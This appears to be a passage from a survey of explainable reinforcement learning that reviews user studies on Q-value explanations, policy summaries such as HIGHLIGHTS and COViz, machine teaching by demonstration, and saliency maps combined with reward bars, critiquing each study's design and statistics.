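Cruz and colleagues recruited 228 people online and analysed 183 responses, after excluding people who finished the survey in under five minutes. Participants saw robots before and after eight actions, in settings that ranged from a simple grid to a real humanoid robot. For each action, they read a sentence that gave either a Q-value or a probability of success, chosen at random, and rated its usefulness from 0 to 10.

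| Self-rated expertise in machine learning | Q-value sentence | Probability sentence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low (84 people) | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| High (22 people) | 7.33 | 8.36 |

The significance tests compared each average with 5 rather than with the other kind of sentence, but the gap among non-experts is so large that chance is an unlikely explanation. Both kinds of sentence had the same format, and some of the probabilities were just converted Q-values, so the ratings mainly show that people prefer a unit they know, and perhaps that they dislike numbers without a scale. The ratings don't show that people who read "89.7%" could predict the robot's next move, because participants weren't asked to.

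Non-experts also rated contrastive sentences somewhat higher than sentences about a single action (7.88 against 7.25 for probabilities). But the two kinds of sentence explained different actions, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the contrast.

Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, asked 12 people about two explanations from a program that schedules nurses. The program follows written rules, which the paper calls policies, instead of learning its behaviour, and it adds a penalty whenever it breaks one. When a user asks why it gave a nurse a certain day off, it makes a new schedule in which the nurse must work that day and reports which rules that schedule breaks.

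Nine of the 12 participants said each explanation made sense at first reading. Eight thought the first contained the right amount of information. Seven thought the same of the second, while five wanted more from it. The study had no comparison group and no prediction test.

The second explanation also overstated the program's findings. It said that every schedule with the requested change would break a rule, but the program had stopped searching after five seconds without checking them all. A note at the end said only that other schedules might break different rules. None of the 12 participants said the explanation didn't make sense.

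## States and trajectories chosen because they matter to the agent

A recording can show behaviour that nobody has a word for, such as a delivery robot stopping at a black doormat, but someone has to find the right clip. If one run in 200 includes a doormat, a viewer who watches five runs chosen at random has a 2.5% chance of seeing one.

Watching an agent for longer has limited benefit. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, point out that much of what an agent does is of no interest to a viewer, as when a self-driving car sits in traffic for an hour. People who have to watch all of it may give up early or stop paying attention just before the part that matters.

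### The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm

HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips by how much is at stake in them. A state counts as important if the wrong action there would greatly reduce the agent's future reward:

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

Saulières traces this measure to a 1996 work by Clouse. The user sets a budget, which is the number of clips in the summary. Amir and Amir used five clips of 40 states each. The algorithm then watches simulated runs and updates the summary as it goes:

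1. At each step, it calculates the importance of the current state from the agent's Q-values.
2. If the summary has room, it adds the state. If the summary is full, it adds the state only if it is more important than the least important one already there, which it then drops.
3. It saves the surrounding states as a clip, so that viewers can see how the situation arose. Ten of the 40 states come after the important one.
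4. It ignores the next 50 states, so that clips don't overlap.
5. It stops after 50 runs.

Step 4 has a cost. If a moderately important state enters the summary, a far more important one 20 states later can't.

When the most important states resemble each other, all five clips may show nearly the same thing. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary and replaces that state only if the new one is more important. A less important state can therefore stay in the summary as long as no similar state is more important. The designer has to supply a measure of similarity between states.

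### Other definitions of importance

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, define critical states in two ways. One compares the best action with the average action, and t is a threshold that the researcher sets:

max_a Q(s, a) − mean_a Q(s, a) > t

The other definition uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the actions. A state is critical if the entropy is below a threshold, meaning the agent strongly prefers a few actions. An agent that always picks the same action in a given state has zero entropy everywhere, so every state would count as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents to act as randomly as they could without losing much reward. Even then, they found the definition based on Q-values more reliable, because an agent can raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of its environment.

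*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) uses another version of HIGHLIGHTS as a baseline, which measures a state's importance by the gap in value between the best and second-best actions.

The table applies all four definitions to the delivery robot. In a corridor three steps from the door, the robot can go on or turn back. The last row adds an open staircase beside that cell, and falling down it would end the run with a total of −50. The entropy column uses natural logarithms and assumes the robot picks actions with softmax probabilities.

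| State | Q-values | Best − worst | Best − second | Best − average | Entropy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start, choosing a route | 14, 13 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Corridor | 17, 15 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Corridor with staircase | 17, 15, −50 | 67 | 2 | 23 | 0.37 |

Only two of the definitions single out the staircase. The other two rate it the same as the plain corridor because the robot would almost never choose the stairs. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their own measure has the opposite problem. When there are many actions, one of them is often terrible, so a large gap may reveal little about the choice the agent faces.

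The starting cell ranks last under all four definitions, although it is the only one of the three where the robot's choice shows how it weighs mud against extra steps. A viewer may therefore learn little about the agent's priorities from a state that matters greatly to its reward.

The definition of importance also depends on the task. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), which adds reward bars to HIGHLIGHTS clips, varies its definition across environments because the available actions differ.

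### Typical, uncertain and disputed moments

Importance need not be the only reason to show a clip. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, search an agent's history for several kinds of moment:

- states it visited very often or very rarely;
- states where it nearly always took the same action, or where its actions varied a lot;
- states with a value at least as high, or at least as low, as that of every state it could reach next;
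- the most likely path from one of those low points to a high point.

Rare states may show where an agent lacks experience, and frequent states show its routine. The path from a low point to a high point is meant to show a strategy rather than a single moment. For the delivery robot, this path could be an ordinary delivery, from the starting cell to the cell just before the door.

A person choosing between two agents needs to see where they differ. Two delivery robots with mud penalties of 3 and 1.5 would both keep away from staircases, so their HIGHLIGHTS summaries could look identical. Amitai and Amir's method, DISAGREEMENTS, finds states where the two agents would act differently, runs each agent from there for a few steps, and shows both paths together. It ranks the disagreements by the difference in value between the last states of the two paths. For the two robots, the summary would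 include the start of a muddy route, where one turns off and the other drives straight on. It would leave out any mistake that both robots make.

### Choosing the better player

Amir and Amir tested their summaries with three Ms. Pac-Man agents, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants saw summaries of two agents side by side, without the scores, and chose which agent should play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice.

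The first experiment had 40 participants and compared HIGHLIGHTS with random clips and with the first clips of the agent's play. The second had 48 participants and added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The table gives odds ratios for choosing the better agent. An odds ratio of 3 would raise a success rate from 50% to 75%.

| Experiment | Comparison | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---:|
| 1 | HIGHLIGHTS against first clips | 12.09 |
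| 1 | HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 2.38 |
| 2 | HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 3.06 |
| 2 | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 5.15 |
| 2 | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, two weakest agents only | 4.2 |

Every summary had five clips of 40 states, so the differences came from which moments people saw, not from format or length. This is one of the better-controlled results on explanations of agents. It also shows that an unselected video can mislead people badly. The first clips did worst when people compared the strongest agent with the weakest, apparently because the strongest agent took more risks early in the game.

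In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS was significantly better than random clips only for the pair trained on 400 and 2,000 games, and the diverse version significantly improved on the basic one only for the two weakest agents. When people explained their choices between those two agents, they often mentioned that a ghost had caught one or that the other had eaten ghosts. So people could reject an agent that ghosts rarely catch because its summary showed it being caught once. Amir and Amir suggest that summaries should tell viewers how likely each situation is.

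People also had little sense of how good their evidence was. In the second experiment, they were right more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but no more confident.

### Do important states represent the policy?

Huang and colleagues give the main argument for showing people states where the agent's choice of action matters. On an empty motorway, it hardly matters whether a self-driving car speeds up slightly or drifts a little to the left. If the car in front brakes hard, the choice matters a great deal. Someone who has seen the car act correctly in every situation like the second has checked nearly all the situations where something could go wrong, and can ignore the rest.

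The argument holds only if the agent's Q-values are roughly right. Suppose the delivery robot has never encountered a glass door and gives the same value to driving into one as to turning away. The importance of that state is then close to zero, so the summary will leave it out, even though the same error can make the robot crash. Amir and Amir make a milder version of this point, that the less accurate Q-values of their weaker agents may have made those agents' summaries less useful.

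Huang and colleagues expected viewers to catch such blind spots by noticing that a critical state was missing. They tested this with the game Pong and 72 participants in six groups. Five groups saw a set of critical states, either correct or with one error, and the sixth was told only that the agent won 95% of its games. Participants then said in which of six situations they would take control.

Seeing a state in which the agent moved the wrong way clearly lowered trust (p < 0.0001), but a missing state did not significantly lower it. People who saw a set with a missing or surplus state took control somewhat more often, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). Viewers responded to a visible mistake and mostly overlooked a missing state, as one might fear. Seeing correct behaviour didn't fully reassure them, since nearly half of those who saw the correct set would still have taken over in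 a situation like one the agent had just handled.

A second study used two agents that had learned to steer through motorway traffic. They crashed about equally often, once per 700 and once per 640 time steps, but the worse one failed in a few simple situations. Sixty people were split into three groups. One group saw each agent in ten critical states, another saw each in randomly chosen states, and the third watched a one-minute recording of each. Only the group that saw critical states was significantly more inclined to take control from the worse agent than from the other (p = 0.001). That group's trust ratings did not differ significantly between the agents.

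This is decent evidence that critical states help people decide how closely to supervise an agent. However, the analysis pooled seven critical situations, so it doesn't show that people would have taken over in those where the worse agent fails. The same group was also less inclined than the others to take control from either agent, which has drawbacks as well as benefits when one of them has faults.

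Testers can look for blind spots without waiting for the agent to flag them. Saulières describes a method by Rupprecht and colleagues that generates new states to meet a goal the user sets. A tester could ask for states in which the robot gives a high value to driving ahead and check whether driving ahead makes sense there. One of these states might show a glass door, and the tester would recognise the problem even though the robot had not.

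The other weakness of important states is that they are unusual. Five clips of the delivery robot passing staircases could lead a supervisor to think that it is usually near them. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) raises a related objection, that states with a large gap in Q-values can give people an idea of what a policy does without being good examples of the states it aims for.

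Sequeira and Gervasio measured how much the choice of clips changes people's beliefs about an agent. They recruited 82 people and analysed answers from 77, who watched three agents play Frogger, a game in which frogs cross a road and then a river. One agent played well. Another could see cars from too far away and became overcautious. The third had received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, compared with 200 for the others, and never entered it. Participants said where each agent spent its time and where it needed practice.

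The table shows how much their answers for the two flawed agents differed from the agents' records, from 0 (the same) to 1 (completely different).

| Clips shown | Overcautious: time | Overcautious: practice | River-avoiding: time | River-avoiding: practice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High points | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Low points | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Frequent and rare states | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
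| One clip of each of six kinds | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.61 |

People formed very different beliefs depending on which clips they saw, even though the format, agents and questions stayed the same. Clips of low points showed them almost perfectly where the river-avoiding agent spent its time, but gave them a very poor idea of where it needed practice. Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that showing only good or only bad moments can mislead people, and that a mixture is safer.

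The last column is partly an artefact of the scoring, though. The researchers measured where an agent needed practice by counting its deaths in each region, and this agent never died in the river because it never went in. A viewer who said the agent needed practice on the river would have been marked wrong, even though it failed to reach the other side because it wouldn't cross.

### Examples tied to one decision

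The summaries so far describe a whole policy, but a viewer who wants to know about one decision can look at what the agent did in a similar situation. Towers and colleagues included a method of this kind, the dataset similarity explanation, in their test with four Ms. Pac-Man agents. It searches a collection of earlier play for an observation similar to the agent's current one and shows a video of what the agent did next.

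The video shows real behaviour, and choosing it doesn't require Q-values. Its usefulness depends on how similarity is measured. Two images of a floor can match in every pixel except those of one mud cell, so the closest match to a muddy floor may be a clean one, on which the delivery robot takes the short route. A viewer would then wrongly expect the robot to take the short route on the muddy floor. A designer could instead compare the robot's internal representations of the floors, which should differ if the robot distinguishes between them.

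Even a good match shows only the action the agent chose. Sequeira and Gervasio describe their own summaries only as material that people can interpret, not as explanations. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) also show an alternative action. Their method, COViz, makes the agent take its second-best action, lets it follow its usual policy afterwards, and shows the result alongside what really happened. In their motorway simulator, a red rectangle separates from the agent's car and follows the path the car would have taken over seven steps.

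COViz can do this for any state. To pick a few for a summary, it compares the values of the last states on the two paths, where p marks the real path, q the alternative and k the number of steps:

Im(s) = |V(s^p_k) − V(s^q_k)|

This formula leaves out rewards received along the way. After two steps, the delivery robot's position is worth 16 on the detour and 18 on the short route, because on the short route it has already taken the penalty for the mud. The score is 2, but the difference favours the route the robot rejected. After seven steps, both deliveries are over and the score is 0. The motorway has no finishing line, so a score of 0 for this reason is less of a concern there, but the difference can still favour the rejected option.

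Amitai and colleagues also tried selecting states by the gap in Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does. In those states, the agents had such a strong incentive to return to their original path that they did so almost immediately, so the two videos looked nearly the same.

### What people learned from seeing the alternative

To test COViz, Amitai and colleagues trained three driving agents with different rewards for changing lanes, going fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants saw four scenes for each agent and then judged which of two rewards the agent prioritised. In the first study, the researchers analysed answers from 115 people in four groups.

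| Explanation | Correct | Satisfaction (out of 7) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clips only | 31% | 5.40 |
| Outcomes of both actions | 42% | 4.90 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 5.06 |
| Outcomes and reward bars | 64% | 5.29 |

In a second study, 49 people tried all three explanations and scored 40%, 48% and 63%. Outcomes alone and reward bars alone did not differ significantly in either study, while the combination did significantly better than each.

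The scores for single explanations are low. Amitai and colleagues describe them as better than random, but their example question offers two answers, so guessing would score 50%. If the other questions were similar, people who saw only the outcomes scored below chance. One agent was especially hard to interpret because it preferred both changing lanes and being in the right-hand lane. Moving into that lane satisfies both preferences, so a viewer who sees where the action leads still can't tell which one the agent was pursuing.

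Participants' satisfaction ratings were not a guide to their accuracy. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, and the least accurate group gave the highest average rating. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked the outcome videos first, although those videos produced the lowest score.

### Clips against a written summary

A newer approach, *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), records 50 runs of an agent, converts each observation and action into words, and has a language model summarise the agent's behaviour. The paper compares these summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos of three agents that had to find a key and unlock a door. One agent could see well, one could see only nearby cells, and one acted at random.

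Of the 192 people in the analysis, 75.5% thought the text was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. Participants then matched a summary, in text or video, to one of three short recordings. They did better than guessing with both formats, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats for any of the three agents. For the short-sighted agent, however, people given the text were significantly more confident.

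The text and video also differed in content here, since the text condensed 50 whole runs and the video showed 20 short moments from 300. Participants often liked the text because it interpreted the behaviour for them. One said the agent sometimes turned at odd corners in the video and that "the summary explains why". But the language model had only a log of the runs, so any reason it gave was an inference.

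Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning checked the summaries against recordings. The points in the text scored 82% for accuracy on average, with half marks for partial matches. One claim, that an agent "frequently checks for walls", scored zero. It sounds like a reason for the agent's movements, but it matched nothing the students had seen the agent do.

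## Demonstrations chosen for what the viewer will infer

The delivery robot's starting cell ranked last under every measure of importance, but it would rank near the top if we chose examples by how much they teach the viewer about the robot's rewards. This approach models the viewer as a learner who infers which rewards would make the robot's behaviour optimal. That kind of inference is called inverse reinforcement learning, and choosing examples to suit a particular model of a learner is called machine teaching.

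### What one detour rules out

Suppose the viewer knows that the robot's reward depends on deliveries, steps and mud, but doesn't know the weights. They see the robot take 2 extra steps to avoid one mud cell. If the robot always takes the best route, the detour must be worth at least as much as the short route:

w · (μ_detour − μ_short) ≥ 0

Here μ lists how much of each feature a route contains. The detour has 2 more steps and 1 fewer mud cell than the short route, so the difference in μ is (0, 2, −1), which gives 2w_step − w_mud ≥ 0. If the step penalty is 1, the mud penalty is at least 2.

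On another floor, the detour would take 4 extra steps, and the robot drives through the mud instead. The same calculation gives a penalty of at most 4. This rules out a penalty of 300, which the first clip allowed. Floors with more mud narrow the range further.

| What the robot does | Mud penalty |
|---|---|
| Takes 2 extra steps to avoid one mud cell | at least 2 |
| Crosses one mud cell to save 4 steps | at most 4 |
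| Takes 8 extra steps to avoid three mud cells | at least 2.67 |
| Crosses three mud cells to save 10 steps | at most 3.33 |

Each possible list of three weights is a point in space. A demonstration rules out every point on one side of a plane through that space, leaving a half-space. The points that remain after all the demonstrations make up their behaviour equivalence class, the set of reward functions under which everything the viewer saw would still be the best behaviour. The smaller this region, the more the viewer can infer about the weights. The viewer can only infer the ratios between them, because multiplying every weight by ten would not change what the robot does.

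*Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* writes the teacher's problem as

minimise effort(D), subject to π\*(r(D)) = π\*(r\*)

D is the set of demonstrations, r\* is the true reward, r(D) is the reward the learner infers, and π\* is the best policy for a given reward. Effort could simply be the number of examples. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from Brown and Niekum's Set Cover Optimal Teaching algorithm. The algorithm lists the constraints from every possible demonstration, drops those that the others already imply, and repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most remaining constraints. It would keep only the last two rows of the table, since a penalty between 2.67 and 3.33 must also be between 2 and 4. Those two floors are enough for a perfect reasoner, but a person might find them the hardest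 to learn from.

### Viewers who reason approximately

*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) compared an exact model of the viewer with several approximate ones. The exact viewer discards any weights for which the observed path is not the best. An approximate viewer judges the distance, d, between the observed path and the best path for those weights. It then either discards the weights only if d exceeds a tolerance or multiplies their probability by exp(−λd), where λ sets how strict the viewer is.

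With a mud penalty of 1.5, the short route would be half a point better than the detour, so an exact viewer who sees the detour rules out 1.5. A viewer who can't tell apart routes within one point of each other rules out only penalties below 1, so 1.5 remains possible. The distance between routes can also be physical rather than a difference in points. The two routes pass through different cells, so a viewer who compares paths by eye could easily rule out 1.5. A third kind of distance depends only on the general strategy, such as merging in front of another car or behind it.

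The researchers tested these models with a simulated self-driving car and 21,216 possible traffic situations. For each model, an algorithm chose up to ten situations that would best teach that kind of viewer the car's reward. It chose only one for the exact viewer, because every other candidate reward would have produced a slightly different path in that situation. Participants watched the chosen examples and then, in each of six new situations, picked the car's path from four options and rated their confidence. Their score for each answer was the confidence rating, made negative if the answer was wrong. The analysis covered 161 of the 191 people recruited.

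The best of the five approximate models used physical distance with a fixed tolerance. People shown examples chosen with this model did significantly better than people shown examples chosen for exact inference (p = 0.025), but Huang and colleagues picked the model after seeing the results, so the comparison is biased in its favour. People taught with it also did not do significantly better than a separately recruited group shown eight randomly chosen examples (p = 0.23).

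The number of examples was almost unrelated to performance (r = 0.03). It mattered more whether people had seen both of the car's strategies in a given kind of situation. Someone who saw the car merge behind another car, but never in front, tended to conclude that it always merges behind, and did worse on the missing case than people who had seen neither. With examples added to cover every strategy, the best model beat random examples, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple tests). Examples that covered every strategy but were otherwise random did not significantly beat random examples (p = 0.159).

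### Viewers who imitate

That mistake is hard to explain if people infer a reward and plan from it. It looks more like copying what the car did last time. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) therefore considered a second kind of viewer, who predicts that the agent will do whatever it did in the most similar state, without inferring a reward or goal.

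The two kinds of viewer need different examples. Suppose an imitator has seen only the last two floors in the table, both with three mud cells. A new floor has one mud cell and a detour of 4 extra steps. It looks more like the floor with the 8-step detour than the one with the 10-step detour, so the imitator predicts a detour. A viewer who has worked out that the penalty is at most 3.33 knows the robot will cross the mud. A summary for imitators would show many ordinary floors, so that any new floor resembles one of them. If most of those floors were clean, a viewer trying to infer the mud penalty would learn little.

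Lage and colleagues made summaries for each kind of viewer in two tasks. In one, an agent moved around a grid of coloured tiles. In the other, an agent used six biological readings to choose drugs for a simulated HIV patient, with the disease and drug names disguised. The researchers gave the summaries to simulated viewers and to 147 people, who predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The table shows how often each was right. Random guesses would be right 20% of the time on the grid and 25% in the HIV task.

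| Task | Summary made for | Simulated imitator | Simulated reward-inferrer | People |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HIV | Imitators | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV | Reward-inferrers | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Grid | Imitators | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Grid | Reward-inferrers | 11% | 100% | 37% |

In the HIV task, people did significantly better with the summary for imitators. When they described their method afterwards, 78% said they had matched new patients to similar ones, and only one person described anything like inferring a reward. Lage and colleagues had expected this, because planning towards a goal is hard without understanding what each drug does. One summary showed separate states and the other showed sequences of three, and this difference in layout may account for some of the gap.

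On the grid, the choice of summary made no difference to accuracy, but people who described inferring a goal were right 66% of the time, against 27% for those who described imitation. This comparison includes only 31 people because most descriptions were too vague to classify, and people who reasoned well may also have been better at describing their reasoning.

### Easier examples first

Two borderline cases may not be enough even for a viewer who does infer rewards. Lee and colleagues (2021) started with demonstrations that ruled out few weights and moved on to ones that ruled out many. For the delivery robot, floors with one mud cell would come before floors with three. Among demonstrations that were about equally informative, the method chose those that were least cluttered and most like the previous one, so a viewer might see the same floor twice, the second time with one extra mud cell.

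In two online studies, Lee and colleagues found no strong effect of ordering the examples by difficulty. People did make better predictions on difficult tests after seeing examples chosen to be simple and similar-looking than after seeing ones chosen to be cluttered and dissimilar. This is a rare case where changing how examples look made a difference even though their formal information stayed roughly constant. The comparison doesn't show how much better the simple examples were than ordinary ones.

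### What the viewer expects to see

Viewers learn most from a demonstration that differs from what they expected. Standard inverse reinforcement learning compares the robot's path with paths that change one action and then follow the robot's own policy. In one such path, the robot would turn off towards the detour and then come back through the mud. Few viewers would think of this path, because no single set of weights would produce it.

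*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also by Lee, Admoni and Simmons, uses the viewer's likely expectations for the comparison. The method works in a loop:

1. Sample several sets of weights that the viewer might still believe.
2. For each possible demonstration, work out what a robot with those weights would do.
3. Compare these paths with the real robot's path to find which weights the demonstration would rule out.
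4. Show the demonstration that shrinks the remaining region most, update the region and start again.

After seeing the first detour, the viewer might believe the mud penalty is 5 or 8. On a clean floor, robots with those penalties would behave just like the real one, so the viewer would learn nothing about mud. On a floor where the detour takes 4 extra steps, robots with either penalty would go around the mud, but the real robot goes through it, so that floor makes a good second example.

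The same reasoning can be used to predict how hard a test will be, by measuring how much the weights the viewer still considers possible overlap with the weights that lead to the right answer. Suppose a viewer thinks the penalty could be anything from 2 to 10. If the detour adds 1 step, every value in that range gives the right prediction. If it adds 4, only values below 4 do, which is a quarter of the range, so the test is harder.

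The researchers recruited 216 people and analysed data from 212. Participants watched demonstrations in three grid tasks and predicted the robot's whole path on six new grids per task. They knew which features mattered but not their weights, and abstract shapes hid what the objects were. Half saw demonstrations chosen using the viewer's likely expectations, while the other half saw ones chosen using one-action changes. Some people in each half also had "feature scaffolding", which introduces trade-offs between two features before trade-offs among all three.

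The difficulty measure worked well. People found the best path in 86% of the easy tests, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones, and they were less confident on the harder tests. The methods of choosing examples had mixed results.

| Comparison paths | Feature scaffolding | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One-action changes | No | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| One-action changes | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
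| Viewer's expectations | No | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Viewer's expectations | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Choosing demonstrations with the viewer's expectations in mind raised scores on hard tests from 37% to 44% (p = 0.048) but lowered them on easy tests from 90% to 83% (p = 0.002), with no significant difference overall. Viewers also reported more mental effort. Surprising examples seem to take more work, and the researchers suggest that the first few may have been too far from what people expected.

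Feature scaffolding had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.18), on how informative people found the demonstrations, or on mental effort. With only three features, there may have been little to simplify. The low score of 75% came from the one group whose examples took expectations into account without scaffolding. The score could also be explained by the researchers' decision, in two of the three tasks, to give that group less informative examples at each step so that everyone would see the same number of examples.

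All four sets of demonstrations narrowed the possible weights to the same final region, so a perfect reasoner would have learned the same thing from each. The differences between the groups came from what people were able to infer.

### Testing the viewer along the way

A fixed sequence of examples can't adjust when the viewer fails to learn a lesson. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) added tests during the teaching in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*. Their program represents the viewer's beliefs as many sample sets of weights, called particles. After a demonstration, it lowers the probability of the particles that conflict with it but doesn't delete them. So if the viewer has seen the 2-step detour but still predicts that the robot will cross, the program can raise the probability of particles it had nearly ruled out. An exact model would have deleted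 them, leaving no weights that fit both the demonstration and the answer.

The study compared three teaching methods, with 68 people in each group. The first group saw only demonstrations. The second also took a test after each lesson and saw the correct path if they got it wrong. The third also got another demonstration aimed at their mistake, then more tests until they succeeded. Everyone then predicted the agent's path in new situations. Average regret was 0.42 for the first group, 0.29 for the second and 0.24 for the third. Only the 43% reduction between the first and third groups was significant (p = 0.027), and most of it came from the harder of the two tasks.

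The third group had the same median number of demonstrations and tests as the others, but it practised the skill that the final test measured. No group received extra demonstrations chosen without the model of the viewer. The benefit could therefore come from practice and correction as much as from using a model of the viewer's beliefs. People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ between the groups.

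Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, adapted this approach with 39 participants. Some explained their test answers, and others corrected a wrong path based on a common misunderstanding, such as that the penalty for mud is smaller than the penalty for two actions. Neither task significantly improved predictions, immediately or a day later. Narayan writes in the abstract that the tasks improved retention, but the trend in scores among the 30 people who came back was not significant.

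The written explanations are more informative. Of the 25 people who gave them, 15 mostly reasoned about features and trade-offs, and only 2 mostly imitated earlier examples. Those 15 also tended to predict better. These results support the assumption that people infer rewards, at least in a small grid whose rules they know. The HIV task shows that this can easily change when the rules are unfamiliar.

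### When the model of the viewer is wrong

The main objection to this approach is that it depends on accurate assumptions about the viewer. Testing the viewer partly answers this, because the program can correct its estimate of what they believe. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) also proposes choosing demonstrations by explicitly tracking uncertain beliefs. But a program that considers only different weights will misinterpret a viewer who isn't thinking about weights. If a viewer who was only imitating the examples gave a wrong answer, the program would attribute it to a mistaken belief about the mud penalty and show them another borderline floor.

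The list of features is a more serious weakness. Sanneman and Shah note that Huang and colleagues assume people know the correct features, and Lee and colleagues told their participants what the features were. Outside an experiment, a viewer might think the delivery robot goes round mud because it likes to stay near the wall. In the grid task by Lage and colleagues, some people thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, even though the instructions said that only tile colour mattered. No setting of the colour weights represents that belief, so a program that adjusts only those weights can't detect or correct it.

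The half-spaces also depend on the agent behaving optimally, as the agents in these experiments did. If the delivery robot turned left only out of habit, even a careful viewer would conclude from a detour on the left that crossing mud is at least as bad as taking two steps.

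## Showing two formats together

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, argue for combining saliency maps, which show what information an agent uses in one situation, with policy summaries, which show how it acts in many. People who see both should understand more than someone who sees only a clip of the delivery robot taking the detour, without what it was responding to, or only a saliency map of its starting cell, without what it does elsewhere.

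The case for showing two formats together is strongest when neither alone would be enough to find a fault. Suppose the robot mistakes a black doormat for mud and goes round it on a clean floor. Its reward bars show −3 for mud on the short route, even though the route has no mud. A saliency map highlights the doormat, but doesn't show whether it counts for or against the route. Someone who sees both can work out that the robot is mistaking the doormat for mud. On the original floor, though, the map would add little to the bars, because the viewer can already see the only mud cell.

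Researchers can test the argument with a factorial design, in which one group sees neither format, two groups see one each, and a fourth sees both. Suppose the average scores are 40 with neither format, 50 with maps and 60 with bars. If the group with both also averages 60, the maps add nothing once people have the bars. An average of 70 would mean each format helps as much as it does alone, and anything higher would mean the two together help more than the sum of their separate effects. An average below 60 would mean people do worse when maps are added to the bars.

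### Saliency maps with reward bars

Anderson and colleagues used this design in their study of a simple strategy game. They excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course, and split the remaining 124 people into four groups of about 31. The agent controlled a tank with a quadrant of the map on each side. At each of 14 decisions, it had to attack an object in one of the quadrants. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage.

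At each decision, participants predicted what the agent would attack and gave their reasons before seeing its choice and their group's explanation. This order was sensible, because bars for all four quadrants would have given away the answer. But it means the predictions tested what people had learned from earlier explanations, not how well they could use the one for the current decision.

After the last decision, participants described how the agent worked. A description earned 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than allies, and prefers large, healthy targets. Small bonuses and deductions covered other details.

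| Comparison of description scores | p |
|---|---:|
| Both formats against neither | 0.005 |
| Everyone with bars against everyone without | 0.012 |
| Everyone with maps against everyone without | 0.086 |

The longer report by Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, includes a variance table that implies a substantial gap, about 23 points, between the group with both formats and the group with neither. Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both formats for a significant improvement over no explanation. That result doesn't show that both formats were better than bars alone, and the published tests don't include that comparison.

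Some of the bars' benefit may also come from the scoring. The researchers introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, which is a strong hint that the agent tries to maximise its score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this idea, 36 had seen the bars.

The bars also revealed something that people couldn't have learned by watching the agent. Its Q-values predicted heavy losses from harming its allies, even when it was attacking an enemy. During training it had sometimes tried random actions, including attacks on allies, and its Q-values still included the losses from such attacks after the random actions had stopped. Eight participants noticed this error, and all eight had seen the bars. That is good evidence that the bars contained useful extra information, although more than 50 other people saw them and didn't mention the error.

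The advantage of the maps was less clear. Ten of the 15 people who noticed that the agent became reckless when it was about to die had seen maps, but about half of them would have seen maps even if the maps made no difference.

### The cost of seeing both

At decisions 6, 9 and 11, the group with both formats predicted least accurately and the group with neither predicted most accurately. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to information overload. But with four groups and 14 decisions, each group would come last three or four times by chance, and the researchers picked out these decisions after seeing the results. The group with both formats was also the most accurate at decisions 10 and 12, although no group did better than guessing at either.

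The timing data are better evidence of overload. At every decision, the group with both formats took longer than the control group's time plus the extra time that maps and bars each added alone. It ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Its members also felt more rushed than the separate effects of maps and bars would predict (p = 0.015).

However, the group that saw both formats had more to read than the other two explanation groups combined. They got four rows of maps as well as the bars, while people who saw only maps got one row. The extra time could come from the additional maps rather than from the difficulty of combining two formats. A fairer test would give both groups the same row of maps.

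The two groups that saw bars, one with maps and one without, reported significantly higher mental demand than the group that saw only maps (p = 0.007, with a moderate effect size of 0.54). The group that saw only bars referred to the current state of the game less often than any other group when explaining its predictions. Its members often tried to imagine what the next set of bars would look like instead.

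People with both formats did this too, and 91% of the explanations they imagined involved only the bars. They had four times as many maps as the map group but seem to have made little use of them when predicting.

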